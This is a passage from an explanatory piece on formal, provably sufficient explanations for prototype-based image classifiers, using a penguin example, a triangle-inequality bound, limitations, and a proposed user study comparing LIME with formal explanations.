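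Adding the second-strongest match, the emperor neck patch at 3, makes the explanation sufficient. No other similarity can then exceed 3. Even in the worst case, where the emperor beak and the black back both reach 3 and the royal crest drops to 0, royal scores 95 and emperor 81. One of the two parts that explain "royal penguin" is therefore evidence for the emperor. It is needed because it limits how high the emperor's score can be, much as the black pixels around a handwritten 2 rule out extra strokes.

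Soria and colleagues prove sufficiency without a verifier. An explanation fixes the similarity between certain regions and certain prototypes, and similarity depends on distance. If $z$ is a region and $p_i$ and $p_j$ are prototypes, the triangle inequality gives

$$|d(z, p_j) - d(p_i, p_j)| \;\leq\; d(z, p_i) \;\leq\; d(z, p_j) + d(p_i, p_j)$$

The distance between two prototypes is known once training ends, so fixing one similarity also limits the others. The program uses these limits to bound the class scores and checks whether the predicted class must have the highest score.

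The guarantee covers every image with the stated similarities, but it doesn't identify which changes to the pixels would preserve them. A faint adversarial pattern might raise the similarity to an emperor beak without looking anything like a beak. The explanation would then no longer apply to the altered image, and a viewer couldn't see why. The names in the table are also only there to help the reader. A real network provides image patches, and a person has to work out what each one stands for. Soria and colleagues cite user studies in which people could interpret prototypes, but those studies didn't cover proven explanations built from them.

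### What a fair user study would compare

Neither of the two experiments with people described here showed anyone a formal explanation, so they don't settle whether proofs help. Carter and colleagues asked people to recognise masked pictures, and Shitole and colleagues compared heuristic explanations with one another.

To compare the two methods directly, researchers could show one group of participants LIME's highest-scoring segments and another group a formal explanation made of the same number and kind of segments. Participants would then predict whether the classifier keeps its decision when the image is altered. The alterations would have to include both covered regions and small changes spread over all the free pixels, since using only covered regions would favour LIME and using only small changes would favour the formal explanation. The classifier should get some of the images wrong,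 to test whether either kind of explanation helps participants notice the error.
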